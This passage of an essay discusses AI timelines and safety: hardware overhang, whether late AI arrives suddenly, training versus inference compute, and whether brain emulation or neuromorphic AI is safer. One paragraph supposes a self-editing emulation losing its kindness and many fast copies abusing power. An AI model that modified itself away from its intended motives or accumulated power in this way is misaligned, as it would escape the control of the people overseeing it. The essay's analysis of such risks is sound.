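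If software is easy, someone will build human-level AI as soon as the hardware is barely good enough, with little left over to run extra copies. Hardware improvements will then limit further progress, so AI should arrive early and gradually. If software is hard, hardware will keep improving in the meantime, and by the time of the breakthrough there will be enough to run many copies or very fast ones. AI should then arrive late and suddenly. According to Sandberg's account of their talk, it is hard to argue coherently that AI will come late but smoothly.

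A sceptic who expects the software to take a century might therefore have more reason to worry about safety than an optimist. After decades of disappointing results, few governments would be preparing for a breakthrough. There would be little time to make the new systems safe, and the first developer would have a large advantage and a strong incentive to skip precautions.

### Does late have to mean sudden?

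The argument depends on hardware continuing to improve while the software is missing. If hardware levels off first, as it does in Sandberg's own S-curves, AI could arrive both late and gradually. For example, if hardware stopped improving when the largest affordable machine could run two human-level systems, a software breakthrough 50 years later would have no more spare hardware than one the next day.

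Software may also improve in small steps. An overhang can't build up if developers use each new machine to run the best software they have and sell the results. Language models have developed more like this, and researchers needed larger machines to find better methods. Emulation fits the overhang argument better, because a half-finished emulation may be useless, and nobody would buy time on it.

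The early case also has a gap, because building a trained AI system takes far more computing than running it. The case assumes that a developer with barely enough computing power to build a system has barely enough to run it. If a developer spends 100 days on a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the machine must perform about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. If the finished system needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central figure for the brain, the same machine could run nearly 60,000 copies the next day. Many copies of a trained AI can therefore run from the start, even if hardware was the bottleneck.

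Whether many copies would lead to much smarter AI is a separate dispute. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts it in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, partly because progress could stall if even one essential component is hard to improve. A Global Priorities Institute summary of his paper also cites a finding that exponential growth in hardware has brought only linear gains in performance. If each tenfold increase in hardware adds the same amount of performance, 1,300 times as much hardware adds just over three times that amount. That would make a sudden arrival less dangerous, though 1,300 copies working without rest could still change a lot even if none were cleverer than the first.

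Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers another objection, that AI systems improving their own software would soon run short of computing power for experiments. The objection is weaker when there is an overhang, because the spare hardware could run the experiments.

### Partial knowledge of the brain

Emulation research would produce useful knowledge long before it produced an emulation. A team that worked out the cortex's learning rule could put it into an AI system without scanning anyone's brain. Sandberg and Bostrom mentioned this as a way emulation research could help AI, but Bostrom later treated it as a danger.

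In a 2017 paper on the safety of different routes to human-level AI, Eth compares faithful brain emulations, AI built from scratch, and "neuromorphic" AI, which is based loosely on the brain. He reports that Bostrom considered neuromorphic AI the least safe. It would be messier than AI designed from scratch, which would make it harder to align, meaning to give it the goals its makers intended. It also wouldn't be a copy of anyone, so nobody could count on it having a person's conscience.

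Sandberg's 2010 blog post reached almost the opposite conclusion. He worried most about a late breakthrough with a large hardware overhang, and suggested working harder on scanning so that emulation would arrive while hardware was still scarce. If emulations then gave AI researchers the insights they had been missing, he thought this would be relatively good, because the resulting AI would also arrive early, with little spare hardware to run on. He admitted that slow progress in neuroscience might delay emulation and create the same overhang. Both men were considering what would happen if knowledge from emulation helped AI researchers, but Sandberg was concerned with how suddenly the resulting AI would arrive, and Bostrom with what sort of mind it would be.

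Trained AI has weakened both positions. It became highly capable before emulation did, so holding back neuroscience would no longer keep powerful AI from being built. Its makers also can't fully explain how it works, so it lacks the clear design that was supposed to make AI built from scratch safer than a brain-inspired system. A better learning rule from neuroscience could still speed up AI, so people who think AI is already moving too fast have a reason not to want one.

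Supporters of emulation hope it would start with human motives, so nobody would have to specify them. Sandberg thought this gave it an advantage over AI. The advantage depends on copying the brain very accurately, especially the rules by which it changes. If one type of synapse grew 0.1 per cent too strong each day and nothing corrected it, it would be 44 per cent too strong after a year. Someone who talked to the emulation in its first week might notice nothing wrong. Even a perfect copy might not stay trustworthy if it could edit itself and keep only the cleverest versions, since selecting for intelligence wouldn't preserve kindness. Many people with ordinary human motives have also abused power, and a thousand fast copies of one person would have far more of it than they did.

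### Could AI speed up the neuroscience?

Sandberg and Bostrom expected that powerful AI could greatly speed up neuroscience. AI already helps correct tracing errors in brain maps, which is one reason Schons expects a mouse connectome so soon. It could also fit models to recordings and choose the most informative experiments.

AI can't make laboratory work on brain tissue much faster. Laboratories still have to preserve, stain and image real brains, and an experiment on how a memory changes over a month takes a month. Suppose a project now spends 60 per cent of its time on analysis and planning and 40 per cent on laboratory work. If AI made the analysis and planning instantaneous, the project would finish in 40 per cent of the time, or two and a half times as fast. More robots and microscopes could run experiments side by side, but that wouldn't help when one experiment depends on the result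 of another. A good enough simulation of a synapse might replace some of the laboratory work, once somebody had checked it against real synapses.

AI good enough to do all this would also remove one of the main reasons for emulating a brain. Someone who wants human-level work done could use the AI instead of paying for a scan and a computer with petabytes of memory. Those still interested would mostly want to test drugs on a simulated brain, study how brains work, or copy a particular person.
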